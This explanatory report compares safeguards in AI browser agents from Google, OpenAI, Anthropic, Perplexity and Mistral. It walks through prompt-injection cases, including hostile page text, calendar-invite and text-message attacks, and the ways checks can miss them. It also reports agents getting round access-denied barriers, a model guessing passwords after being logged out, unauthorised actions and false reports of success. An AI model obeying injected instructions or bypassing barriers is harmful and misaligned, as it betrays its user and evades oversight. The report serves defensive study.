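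Google lists sending a message as a step the user confirms in Chrome, while Anthropic relies on an automated check unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic's approach interrupts the user less often, but it is weaker against ordinary mistakes. A check that looks for stolen data or prompt injection could easily let through an email to the wrong person, because the email contains no malicious instruction.

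Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails, files or messages, even with the user's approval. Neowin's *Claude for Chrome can take actions on your behalf within the browser* reported that, for the first testers, Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic has since prohibited purchases, and publishing no longer always needs permission. Anthropic's two current guides conflict on whether Claude may enter sensitive information. The permissions guide allows it if the user agrees, but the safety guide lists it as prohibited.

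Perplexity added a permission system to its Comet browser in November 2025. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025) reports that Comet asks before it clicks links, fills in forms or extracts data, then remembers the answer for the rest of the task. The user can also let Comet browse automatically, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* says Comet still stops and asks before steps such as logging in or making a purchase. TechSpot describes a connector for Gmail or a calendar that the user has to opt in to and can revoke.

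Comet users can give the assistant full control of a site, let it only read the site, or block it from the site. Perplexity says these site settings override the general setting. If someone gives Comet control of a mail site and later disables the assistant in the general setting, it can still act on that site.

| | Asks by default before | What the user can switch off | What one approval covers |
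|---|---|---|---|
| Google's auto browse in Chrome | Starting a task, sending communications, modifying data, submitting forms, scheduling events, opening highly sensitive sites | Auto browse as a whole; no setting stated for confirmations alone | The plan for a task; scope of later confirmations not stated |
| OpenAI's extension | Using a new website or the browser history; sending mail and adding events not stated in the June guide | Requests about websites, but not about history | One use, one site or all sites |
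| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | Actions that its safety check flags, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information; sending mail and adding events not stated | Most requests, and the safety check too | One action or one site |
| Perplexity's Comet | Acting on a page, logging in, making purchases | Requests to browse, by allowing it automatically | The rest of the task, or one site through its settings |

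Mistral, a French AI company, has a more explicit list for Work, its assistant for longer tasks. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. The examples include sending an email, creating a calendar event and accepting an invitation, which Google leaves out. Users can approve a single action or allow one function for the rest of the session. For example, they could let Work create events freely but still have it ask before each email.

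Approval by website can't separate actions in this way, since approving a mail site covers reading, sending and deleting. Users can still approve some services and block others, because OpenAI bases its approval requests on the website's host name, and Gmail and Google Calendar have different ones. If a user allows the calendar and blocks the mailbox, ChatGPT could still contact people by creating an event with guests, because Google Calendar would email the invitations.

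## How does the browser decide when to stop and ask?

Chrome can ask before it sends an email only if the system detects that the next action will send one. Google's security team published its design for this in December 2025, seven weeks before auto browse came out. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several checks between the model that plans the task and the browser that performs the clicks. Some are fixed rules, while others depend on an AI model's judgement. Only a few lead to a question for the user. The others block an action or make Gemini try something else.

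### One email, step by step

In the earlier example, the user has run the "Add event" Skill, which includes the instruction "email the details to Ruth", on the workshop page. The page shows two dates and a request for visitors to send the details to an unfamiliar bookings address. Gemini has already created the calendar event. Suppose it now sends the email through Gmail's web page.

The planner, the model that proposes each action, receives both the Skill's text and the content of the workshop page. Google tries to make it resist instructions on the page by training Gemini on known attacks and by using spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to prioritize instructions from the user and Google over anything on the page. Parker still describes the planner as inherently vulnerable because it has to read pages that anyone could have written. The other checks exist because the planner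 may sometimes propose what an attacker wants.

While the planner works, a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) checks the page for prompt injection. If it finds text deliberately aimed at the assistant, Chrome blocks actions based on that text. The bookings line is hard to classify because its wording would be the same whether or not the address was genuine. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

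The planner then proposes opening Gmail. This is a different site from the workshop page, so a gate first checks whether Gmail is relevant to the task. The Skill mentions an email, so Gmail should pass. If text on the page led the planner to propose opening the user's bank site, the gate should block it because the Skill doesn't involve a bank.

Once Gemini has written the message, it proposes clicking "Send". Before Chrome clicks, a second model built from Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The Critic receives only metadata that briefly describes the proposed action, not the raw page content, so instructions hidden on the workshop page can't reach it directly. If the Critic vetoes the action, it returns feedback and Gemini tries another way. After repeated vetoes, Gemini can hand control back to the user.

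What the Critic can catch depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. If it includes only the click on "Send" in Gmail, the Critic can't distinguish an email to the bookings desk from one to Ruth. If it also includes the recipient, the Critic can detect that a bookings address is an unlikely match for the name "Ruth". Even then, it can't tell Ruth's real address from another that contains her name, because the Skill doesn't give her address. Adding the full address to the Skill might help, but the Critic would still be making a judgement rather than enforcing a rule about recipients.

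The wrong date would probably get past the Critic too. An email that gives 14 January fits the goal of emailing the details as well as one that gives 21 January, and the Critic can't check the page to see which is right. Parker describes this as a tradeoff in which the Critic has less context but a simpler job. Having no access to the page protects the Critic from hostile text, but it also leaves the Critic without the evidence it would need to catch many ordinary mistakes.

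The last checks determine whether the action needs the user's confirmation. Sending a message does, so Chrome should pause and give the user a chance to notice the bookings address. But Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions. If these checks don't recognise the click as sending a message, and the Critic has approved it, Chrome sends the email without asking the user.

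### Fixed rules and model judgements

The hedge in "will try" applies to actions that a model has to recognise. Parker describes three other checks that work as fixed rules.

The first is a list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. Chrome asks the user before Gemini opens a site on the list. Chrome decides whether to ask by comparing the site with the list, so text on a page can't stop it from asking. But this check doesn't protect a site missing from the list, such as a small clinic's booking page, or limit what Gemini does after the user allows it to open a listed site.

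The second rule is the request for permission before Gemini signs in with Google Password Manager. Gemini's judgement plays no part in it.

The third rule concerns web addresses that the model writes itself, which can carry information to whoever runs the site. If a hostile page persuaded Gemini to open an address ending in the subject line of the user's latest email, the site's owner could read that subject line in the server's records, even though nobody had clicked "Send" or submitted a form. Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, which would exclude an address containing a private subject line. Chrome blocks the action without asking the user.

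| Check | How Chrome decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a site on the sensitive-site list | Fixed rule | Chrome asks the user |
| Signing in with a saved password | Fixed rule | Chrome asks the user |
| Opening an address the model wrote | Fixed rule | Chrome blocks it unless it is known and public |
| Opening a site that is new to the task | Model judgement | Chrome allows or blocks the site |
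| Whether an action fits the user's goal | Model judgement (the Critic) | The action passes, or the planner tries again |
| Whether a page contains prompt injection | Model judgement | Chrome blocks actions based on the injected text |
| Whether an action buys, sends or does something else consequential | Largely model judgement | Gemini should ask, or have the user take over |

### Which sites the agent may touch

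Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Because an agent can carry data between origins, Google's design gives each task two lists of origins. Gemini can read content from origins on the read-only list, and can also click and type on those on the read-writable list.

For the "Add event" Skill, the workshop page could be read-only, because Gemini only needs to read the event's details there. Gmail and Calendar would be read-writable. If the page caused the planner to try to type Ruth's address into the page's contact form, Chrome would block it, regardless of the planner's stated reason. The two lists can't prevent an email to the bookings desk, because Gmail has to be writable for the Skill to work.

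The lists also limit what reaches the model. Many pages contain iframes, frames that display content from another site, often advertising. In the full design, Chrome leaves out any iframe whose origin is not on the lists, so instructions hidden in an unlisted advertiser's frame can't reach Gemini. A malicious product review would still reach it, because the review is part of the shop's own page.

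A model decides which origins belong on the lists. According to Parker, a variant of the Critic acts as a gate, checking each new site for relevance, including when a page automatically sends the browser to another site. Like the Critic, it doesn't read untrusted pages. The user can also share pages with Gemini, but the planner can't add an origin without the gate's approval. The browser enforces some of the limits, for instance by withholding data from origins the model may not read. The gate may wrongly admit a site, but a planner compromised by an injection can't simply ignore the lists, as it could if it enforced its own limits.

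Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. That version could keep Gemini from clicking and typing on unrelated sites, but it had no separate list of sites that Gemini could only read.

Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same main parts to business customers: the Critic, the origin limits and human approval. It doesn't mention a read-only list, so it's unclear whether Google has added one. It describes confirmation more firmly than Parker did, saying that Chrome "acts as the enforcement mechanism" and requires approval before any high-stakes action. Its examples are a contract, a financial transaction and a mass email, none of which covers a single message like the one to Ruth. It also names no new mechanism that would justify dropping Parker's "try".

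Businesses can add their own rules. Berschadski says that a paid version of Chrome for companies applies data-loss rules to both agents and employees, and that an agent can't export data its user isn't allowed to export. Such a rule can stop a confidential file from leaving the company regardless of the planner's or the Critic's output, but it doesn't protect a private user's mailbox.

### A named call and an unlabelled button

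The email to Ruth would be easier to recognise if Gemini sent it through the connected Gmail app, because the request would include the operation's name. A short piece of ordinary code could hold every "send message" request until the user approved it. For "create event", the code could also check whether the guest list is empty.

Parker says that Chrome sorts calls to such tools into reads and writes, and checks that they suit the task. Sorting them is simple because each tool's developer knows in advance what the tool does. Checking that a call suits the task still takes judgement. "Create event" is plainly a write, but you can't tell from the name whether the date is right or the user wanted to invite the guest.

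On an unfamiliar website, the system has to work out what a button does before it can tell whether clicking it would only read information or change something. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) explains why this is difficult, drawing on a year of running a browser agent on real tasks at FillApp, the company Vardanyan founded to make it. An agent can look at a screenshot, but models often misplace clicks on small, crowded targets such as the days in a date picker. It can also use the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page that browsers maintain for screen readers. A well-made button appears there with its role and label, but many sites leave buttons unlabelled, and even well-known form builders do this with the controls that open calendars and menus.

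A button labelled "Send" in Gmail is an easy case. On a small venue's booking site, the equivalent might be an arrow icon with no label, or a button marked "Done" that saves the form, emails the organiser and adds the user to a mailing list. The planner might guess the button's purpose from the rest of the page, and a check that receives only a description of the click would rely on that guess.

### The case for limits in ordinary code

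Vardanyan argues that developers should not let language models make safety decisions. Prompt injection will sometimes succeed, and Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email and banking. Vardanyan also argues that adding a classifier doesn't solve the problem, because it reads the same hostile page and an attacker can write text that fools it too.

Vardanyan proposes replacing the model's judgement with three kinds of limit. The first is a fixed list of sites, so that an agent built to copy customer records into Salesforce can open only the customer database and Salesforce. The second is a rule in the code that performs the clicks. It blocks any button whose label contains a word such as "delete", "refund" or "transfer" until the user confirms. The third is specialisation. For example, an agent that researches people on LinkedIn should have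 no access to email, so that an attack on it can't reach the mailbox.

Each of these rules works the same way however persuasive a page is, and a programmer can read and test it. But the keyword rule depends on labels, which Vardanyan has shown to be unreliable. A rule for "send" would stop the click in Gmail but miss the arrow icon on the venue's site, and it could miss a button in another language. A rule for "transfer" would stop an agent that was only looking up where to change trains.

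A fixed list of sites doesn't suit a general assistant. Someone who asks for quotes from local plumbers doesn't know which sites the assistant will need, because finding them is part of the job. Google therefore has a model draw up the lists during the task. This keeps auto browse flexible, but the limits are only as good as the model's accuracy in identifying relevant sites.

Vardanyan's objection to classifiers also applies less directly to the Critic, which never reads the page. An attacker would have to go through the planner, for example by getting it to propose an action whose description sounds innocent. That is harder than writing text to fool a classifier, although Parker claims only that the web can't poison the Critic "directly".

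Fixed limits suit saved prompts better than they suit most requests. The "Add event" Skill may run on any event page, but it only needs to write to Calendar and Gmail. Chrome could store those two sites with the Skill and block clicks everywhere else without using a model. However, Chromium's record for a Skill has no field for such a list, and even with a site limit, Gemini would still choose the recipient.

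### Following data from one site to another

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed rules for the data an agent carries. It builds on the same-origin policy, which stops code on one origin from reading another's data. A person may still copy text from one site and paste it into another because they have chosen to, but an agent can do this without anyone choosing it. The proposed system, SOPGuard, stops the agent at that point and asks the user.

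SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin it came from. If the agent uses what it has read to write new text, such as a summary, that text inherits the labels of all its sources. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, the browser shows a warning that names the origins and types the text only if the user approves.

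In the workshop example, the date and the room would carry the workshop site's label. When Gemini typed them into Gmail, the labels would not match and the user would get a warning, even if the message was going to Ruth. The "Add event" Skill moves details from one site to another, so it would trigger a warning nearly every time. With Google's origin lists, by contrast, data can move from one site to another once both are on the lists, without the user being asked about the sites themselves.

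The test results are strong but should be interpreted with some care. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of mostly synthetic web pages, with ten kinds of private source, including email and calendars, and five kinds of destination, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Existing agentic browsers often leaked private data from the sources to the destinations when under attack. They could also leak data without an attacker. In one such test, a page contained an iframe from another site, and the user asked the agent to summarise the page and enter the summary in a text box. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, copied private data out of the iframe in every run, with each of three models. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and no page contained an attack.

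When Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the violation rate on the benchmark fell to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the researchers found no statistically significant loss in how well the browser completed them. They did not test Chrome.

The zero covers only transfers that nobody approved. If a user clicks "Approve" on a warning without reading it and the data leaks, the researchers don't count it as a violation. They also count a leak only when the agent's text exactly matches the data the attacker wanted, so they might miss a partial leak.

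SOPGuard also relies partly on a model's judgment. It uses ordinary code to compare two origins, but the agent's own model to trace which sources went into a summary. To test this tracing, the researchers compared the model's list of origins with a correct list made by people. They divided the number of origins appearing on both lists by the number appearing on at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with material from two to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower. An attacker can target this step by planting text that makes the model credit the data to the wrong site. In tests, the more sophisticated of these attacks raised the violation rate only slightly and needed many more attempts.

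The browser could use a simpler method that needs no model, labeling every new piece of text with every site the agent has visited during the task. This would miss nothing, but Wang and colleagues rejected it because the agent would have to ask about text that had never left its own site.

Neither origin lists nor SOPGuard would stop a stranger's email from getting the assistant to forward the user's bank statement. The instruction, the statement and the "Forward" button are all on Gmail's origin, so no data crosses from one site to another in the browser. Only a check on the action itself could prevent this, so it still matters how reliably assistants recognise actions that need confirmation.

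### How often assistants ask when they should

The usual measure is confirmation recall, the share of consequential actions that the assistant pauses to ask about first. Parker and Berschadski don't report this figure for Chrome. The published numbers come from OpenAI's system cards, the reports on risks and tests that it releases with new models.

Operator was an OpenAI agent with its own remote browser. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI chose the categories by how much harm an action could do and how hard it would be to reverse. OpenAI's policy covered sending emails and deleting calendar events. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of cases on average. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, which asked for confirmation in 94% of cases on the same test and in 100% of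 cases involving financial transactions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports 91.0% for Operator's successor. OpenAI calls this an underestimate, apparently because the test marked many correct responses as failures. Results were better for the most serious actions, at 99.9% for high-stakes communications and 100% for payments and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document. The same card reports 90.8% and 92.1% for Operator's two versions, lower than the figures in their own cards, so a difference of a point or two between these tests means little.

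In 2026 OpenAI changed both the method and the test. It had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model now follows a written policy that it receives with its other instructions. OpenAI can correct that policy without retraining the model, and developers who build on the model can adjust when it asks, within OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. Two products that use the same model may therefore ask at different times. As of March, ordinary users did not yet have this control.

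OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, has results for four models on the user-confirmation test:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These scores are probably recall, but OpenAI doesn't define them or give the number of test cases. The 0.98 for GPT-5.5 could mean one missed email out of 50 or 20 out of 1,000, and with only 50 cases, the drop from GPT-5.4 could be chance. Since the test was new in March, nobody can tell from these numbers whether assistants ask more reliably than they did in 2025. In both years, though, the models did better on payments and important messages than on the general category.

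It is also unclear which emails count as high-stakes. A message to Ruth about a workshop might fall into the general category, where the scores are lower.

### What 95% means over twenty actions

At a recall of 95%, the chance that the assistant misses at least one confirmation grows with the number of actions that need one. Suppose a task includes 20 such actions, and the assistant has a 95% chance of asking before each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it asks all 20 times is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In nearly two tasks out of three, at least one action would go through without confirmation.

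With a recall of 98%, the chance of catching all 20 rises to about 67%, and with 99.9% it is about 98%. A 95% chance would require a recall of roughly 99.7% per action.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a check fails to recognise the arrow icon on a venue's site as a "Send" button, it will probably fail again next time. At the extreme, the assistant would ask all 20 times in 95% of tasks and never ask in the other 5%. More tasks would then have no errors, but the failures would be worse. This is a particular risk for saved prompts, which repeat the same action on similar pages.

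A missed confirmation causes harm only if the action is wrong. OpenAI ran an early version of Operator, without safeguards, on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. If 5% of tasks contain a serious mistake, and the assistant fails to ask for confirmation in 8% of those, about four tasks in a thousand end in a serious mistake that the user had no chance to stop.

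OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. With a recall of 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes that confirmations show them for that estimate to hold. The recall test doesn't measure how many they catch, because it ends when the assistant asks for confirmation.

Attacks make the average even less informative, because an attacker can look for the one kind of action that the assistant fails to recognise and use it every time, whereas ordinary mistakes are spread across easy and difficult actions. For example, someone who builds a hostile page would have little reason to attempt a payment, where recall is close to 100%, if an unusual form could send the same data out unnoticed.

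### Asking when there is no need

An assistant could reach 100% recall by asking before every click, so recall should be read alongside how often the assistant stops the user for something harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card includes this error, as "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", in a set of tests for deceptive behaviour, after earlier research had found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

Few actions in a task are consequential, so even a low rate of needless questions can make up a large share of the total. Suppose Gemini makes 40 clicks to book a workshop, two of which need confirmation. If it asks before 95% of the clicks that need confirmation and 5% of those that don't, it will average 1.9 useful questions and 1.9 needless ones. Half its questions would then waste the user's time, which matters if needless questions teach people to approve without reading.

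The same problem affects the classifiers that look for prompt injection. Operator had a monitor that paused the task when it detected a possible attack. It caught 99% of 77 attempts from OpenAI's own attack exercises and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. A task that passed through 30 screens would have had roughly a 10% chance of a needless pause.

Wang and colleagues got much worse results from five published detectors, none of them Chrome's. For each of five kinds of site, they tested every detector on 100 pages with injected text and 100 clean pages from the real web. WARD missed at most 2% of the injected pages but flagged 26% to 47% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe raised somewhat fewer false alarms on most kinds of site but missed 41% to 64% of the injected pages. These results may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI tested with attacks and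 screens from its own product.

Operator also had a way to protect a mailbox without recognising each action. On sites such as email services, it went into "watch mode", which paused the task whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The rule depended on the site, so it applied to both a button marked "Send" and an unlabelled arrow. The drawback was that the user had to watch the agent work.

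It can be hard to tell which questions are unnecessary. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to delete all emails under a certain Gmail label. Operator selects them and then asks whether to proceed. The question may seem redundant because the user has just requested the deletion, but it lets the user check that Operator has selected the right emails. Asking is more justified before Gemini sends an email for the "Add event" Skill, because the user wrote the instruction before seeing the page.

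## What can go wrong inside your accounts, and how often does it?

An assistant can do damage in an account even when no one attacks it. Besides the wrong clicks, unwanted purchases and false reports of success mentioned earlier, Google warns that Gemini may put the wrong quantity of an item in a shopping basket. Google gives no rates for these mistakes.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. A wrong quantity shows up in the basket, and since Google wants the user to complete the payment, she can correct it before then. Clicking "Reply all" instead of "Reply" can't be undone once the email has been sent. A false report of success can go unnoticed the longest. If Gemini reports that it has cancelled a hotel room and it hasn't, the user may find out only from the bill. Confirmation can't help with this, because Chrome asks the user to confirm actions and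 no cancellation took place.

OpenAI has published figures on actions that nobody asked for. Its early trial of Operator, in which the agent emailed the wrong person, covered only 100 requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer test of several models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The models included GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

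OpenAI ran the test with and without its written confirmation policy. Users get the policy by default.

| Unintended outcome | Sol without the policy | Sol with the policy | Astra without the policy | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data disclosed | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
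| Destructive action, such as data loss | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some categories have higher rates than the total, so OpenAI probably calculated each rate only over the tasks where that mistake was possible. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks.

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, but its unauthorised messages by only about a third. This may be because a purchase usually ends in an obvious payment step, while a message can also go out as a comment, an invitation or a shared document. Astra sent far fewer unauthorised messages than Sol even without the policy, so most of the improvement in messages between Sol and Astra came from the model itself.

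Adding the policy barely changed how often Astra disclosed private data. A model instructed to ask before sending an email may fail to recognize that filling in a form field can reveal just as much.

These rates come from deliberately hard tasks, so everyday rates are probably lower. They still matter for agents that work unsupervised, such as OpenAI's always-on dots, which run on Astra.

Models can also cause trouble by being too persistent. In another of OpenAI's tests, the model ran into a barrier it should have respected, such as an access-denied error. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, although the stakes were mostly low and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Someone who asks an assistant to look something up in a colleague's calendar would probably want it to report that the calendar is private rather than look for another way in.

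Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an evaluation in which a service accidentally logged out an early version of the model. The model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another route that somebody had left open. Anthropic calls such cases very rare.

### From a private account to a website

Google warns that auto browse can share information from the chat with websites. When Gemini looks something up in a connected app, the answer becomes part of the chat, and Gemini can use anything in the chat when it fills in a form.

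Suppose a user asks Gemini to find a plumber who can come when she is free next week. Gemini checks her calendar through the connected app and sees a hospital appointment on Tuesday afternoon. A plumber's quote form asks for convenient times, so Gemini writes that she will be home on Tuesday after her hospital appointment. The plumber now knows something about her health, although no attacker was involved and each step was a reasonable part of the job.

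Chrome's limits on which sites Gemini may use don't prevent this, because the plumber's site is relevant to the task and Gemini has to type there. The confirmation before the form is submitted could prevent it if the user reads what Gemini put in the box. But code on a web page can read a field before anyone clicks "Submit", and some sites save unfinished forms. On such a site, her details could reach the plumber before Chrome shows the confirmation.

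Starting a new chat for each task keeps information from earlier lookups out of later forms. It wouldn't help with the plumber, since that task needs both the calendar and the form. The user could instead check her calendar herself and give Gemini only the free times.

An attacker can also use a hostile page to cause this kind of transfer deliberately. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February. In four of them, an injected instruction on one page could make the agent read data from another site, despite the same-origin policy. The finding is valuable because the researchers had no stake in any of these products, but a count of vulnerable browsers doesn't measure how often an attack on a particular user's browser would work.

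### Anyone can write to a mailbox

A malicious web page can only affect an assistant that visits it. A mailbox is easier to reach because anyone who knows the address can send an email, which stays there until the assistant reads it. Many calendars also show invitations before their owner has answered them. When the owner asks what is on today, the assistant reads any invitation from a stranger along with the other events, and it has permission to use the owner's mail and calendar.

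Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested how much damage this could do by attacking three versions of Gemini (the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant) about a year before auto browse came out. Anyone who could email the user, send her an invitation or share a document with her could plant the hostile text. An ordinary question to Gemini about her mail, meetings or files was enough to trigger it. In 14 demonstrations, all on the researchers' own accounts, the results included deleted calendar events, leaked emails and a video stream of the user over Zoom. Gemini also switched on a boiler and opened the windows in an apartment.

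The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, which doesn't mean that 73% of attacks succeeded. They scored the likelihood of each threat from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as the equipment and expertise it required, and averaged the scores. For impact, they used the worst of four kinds of damage: financial, operational, safety or privacy. They then used a grid to combine likelihood and impact into one rating.

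For example, an attack that a layperson could prepare in less than a day on a laptop and launch at any time scores 3 on each of those four factors. It also requires the victim's email address and an everyday question to Gemini, which score 2 each. The average is 16/6, or about 2.7, which counts as very likely. If the attack deletes a meeting that the user can easily reschedule, the impact is minor and the risk is medium. If it leaks the user's emails, both the impact and the risk are critical. The ratings were high largely because the attacks were easy.

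Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added stricter confirmation for sensitive actions, tighter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. They used the same scoring method for this estimate, so it depends on their judgement of how well the defences work.

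The researchers had made the attacks work on the real product and sent Google the videos, so Google undersold the techniques when it called them "theoretical" in a statement printed in the paper. The attacks did not, however, affect anyone outside the research team.

In January 2026, after Google had added these defences, the security firm Miggo reported another calendar attack. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* explains that the attacker only had to send the user an invitation. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event. Many companies' calendar settings allowed the attacker to see that event.

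SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes this as happening without user interaction. It's true that the user didn't have to accept or click anything, but she did have to ask Gemini about her calendar.

The leak involved only a new event, with no email or outside website. Chrome's list of steps to confirm includes scheduling events, and a request for confirmation might have alerted the user to an event she hadn't asked for. Google confirmed Miggo's findings and mitigated the flaw, according to Security Boulevard, which doesn't describe the change. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, argues that filters struggle with this kind of text because it looks like something the user might have asked for. The line about the bookings desk on the workshop page is hard to filter for the same reason.

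Hostile text can also reach an assistant through a phone. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes a second study by SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, in which researchers attacked Gemini with an ordinary text message. This worked because Gemini on Android can read notifications. The researchers got past several of Google's checks, partly by misleading the user about what she was approving. They could also plant instructions in Gemini's long-term memory, which all devices on the account share, so a message to someone's phone could influence the assistant that handles her email on a computer. Google has fixed these flaws too.

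### How often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted. Anthropic publishes this rate for browser use. In July 2026 it tested Opus 5 in 129 environments containing attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each. The attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts with all the safeguards around the model removed, and in none with auto mode turned on. Auto mode scans incoming content for injected instructions and separately blocks actions that look dangerous.

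OpenAI reports that, with safeguards on, an attacker who had 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time. The figure comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. The benchmark uses attacks that people had found in a competition. They cover coding, computer use and other tools, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for browsers.

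| Reported by | Model | Size of test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 129 environments | 10 each | Off | 3.70% of attempts; 11 environments |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 129 environments | 10 each | Auto mode | None |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 environments | 10 each | Off | 31.5% of attempts; 81 environments |
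| Same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 environments | 10 each | Auto mode | 0.08% of attempts; 1 environment |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | Up to 15 | Off | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | Up to 15 | Any built into the public service | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 | Not stated | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
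| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |

The Claude figures in the browser test are for models with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

Google has no row because it had published no comparable figure. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models as of June 2026. That month, The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google claimed to have trained that model against prompt injection but had not published test results. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google tests simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without each defence, but gives no rates.

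Outsiders have tested Google's models, but not auto browse with all its checks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in late 2025 that attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The Gemini model tested was older and lacked Chrome's other protections, so the result is a poor guide to auto browse today.

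### Reading the zero

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls Anthropic's result a big deal, but notes that the rate of zero successful attacks holds only with auto mode. The result is very good, but zero successes in a test don't prove that the true rate is zero. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which gives about 0.23% if the 1,290 attempts are independent. But the ten attempts in each environment are closely related, and counting each environment only once raises the limit to about 2.3%.

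Without safeguards, the successful attempts were concentrated in a few environments. At 3.70% per attempt, ten independent tries would have broken into about 31% of the environments. The attackers broke into 11 of the 129, or 8.5%, and about four in ten tries on those 11 worked. An attacker who finds a weakness can therefore expect to use it again.

The zero also applies only to some users. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, a separate product, and gives no separate result for the Claude in Chrome extension. A user who chooses "Skip all approvals" in the extension turns off the check on actions, so she can't rely on the zero. The 3.70% isn't realistic for Cowork users either, because Cowork always scans incoming content and Anthropic removed that scan only for the test. Anthropic's browser table has no figure for scanning alone or for harmless tasks that auto mode blocked by mistake.

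A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5.

### Why these rates don't make a ranking

The attack success rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) can't be compared directly because they come from different versions of the Gray Swan benchmark. Sol was tested on both versions, and its rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's document and 27.0% in OpenAI's, even though both allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI's version included attacks from a later round of the competition, which may have been harder. Anthropic also tested its models without safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with them.

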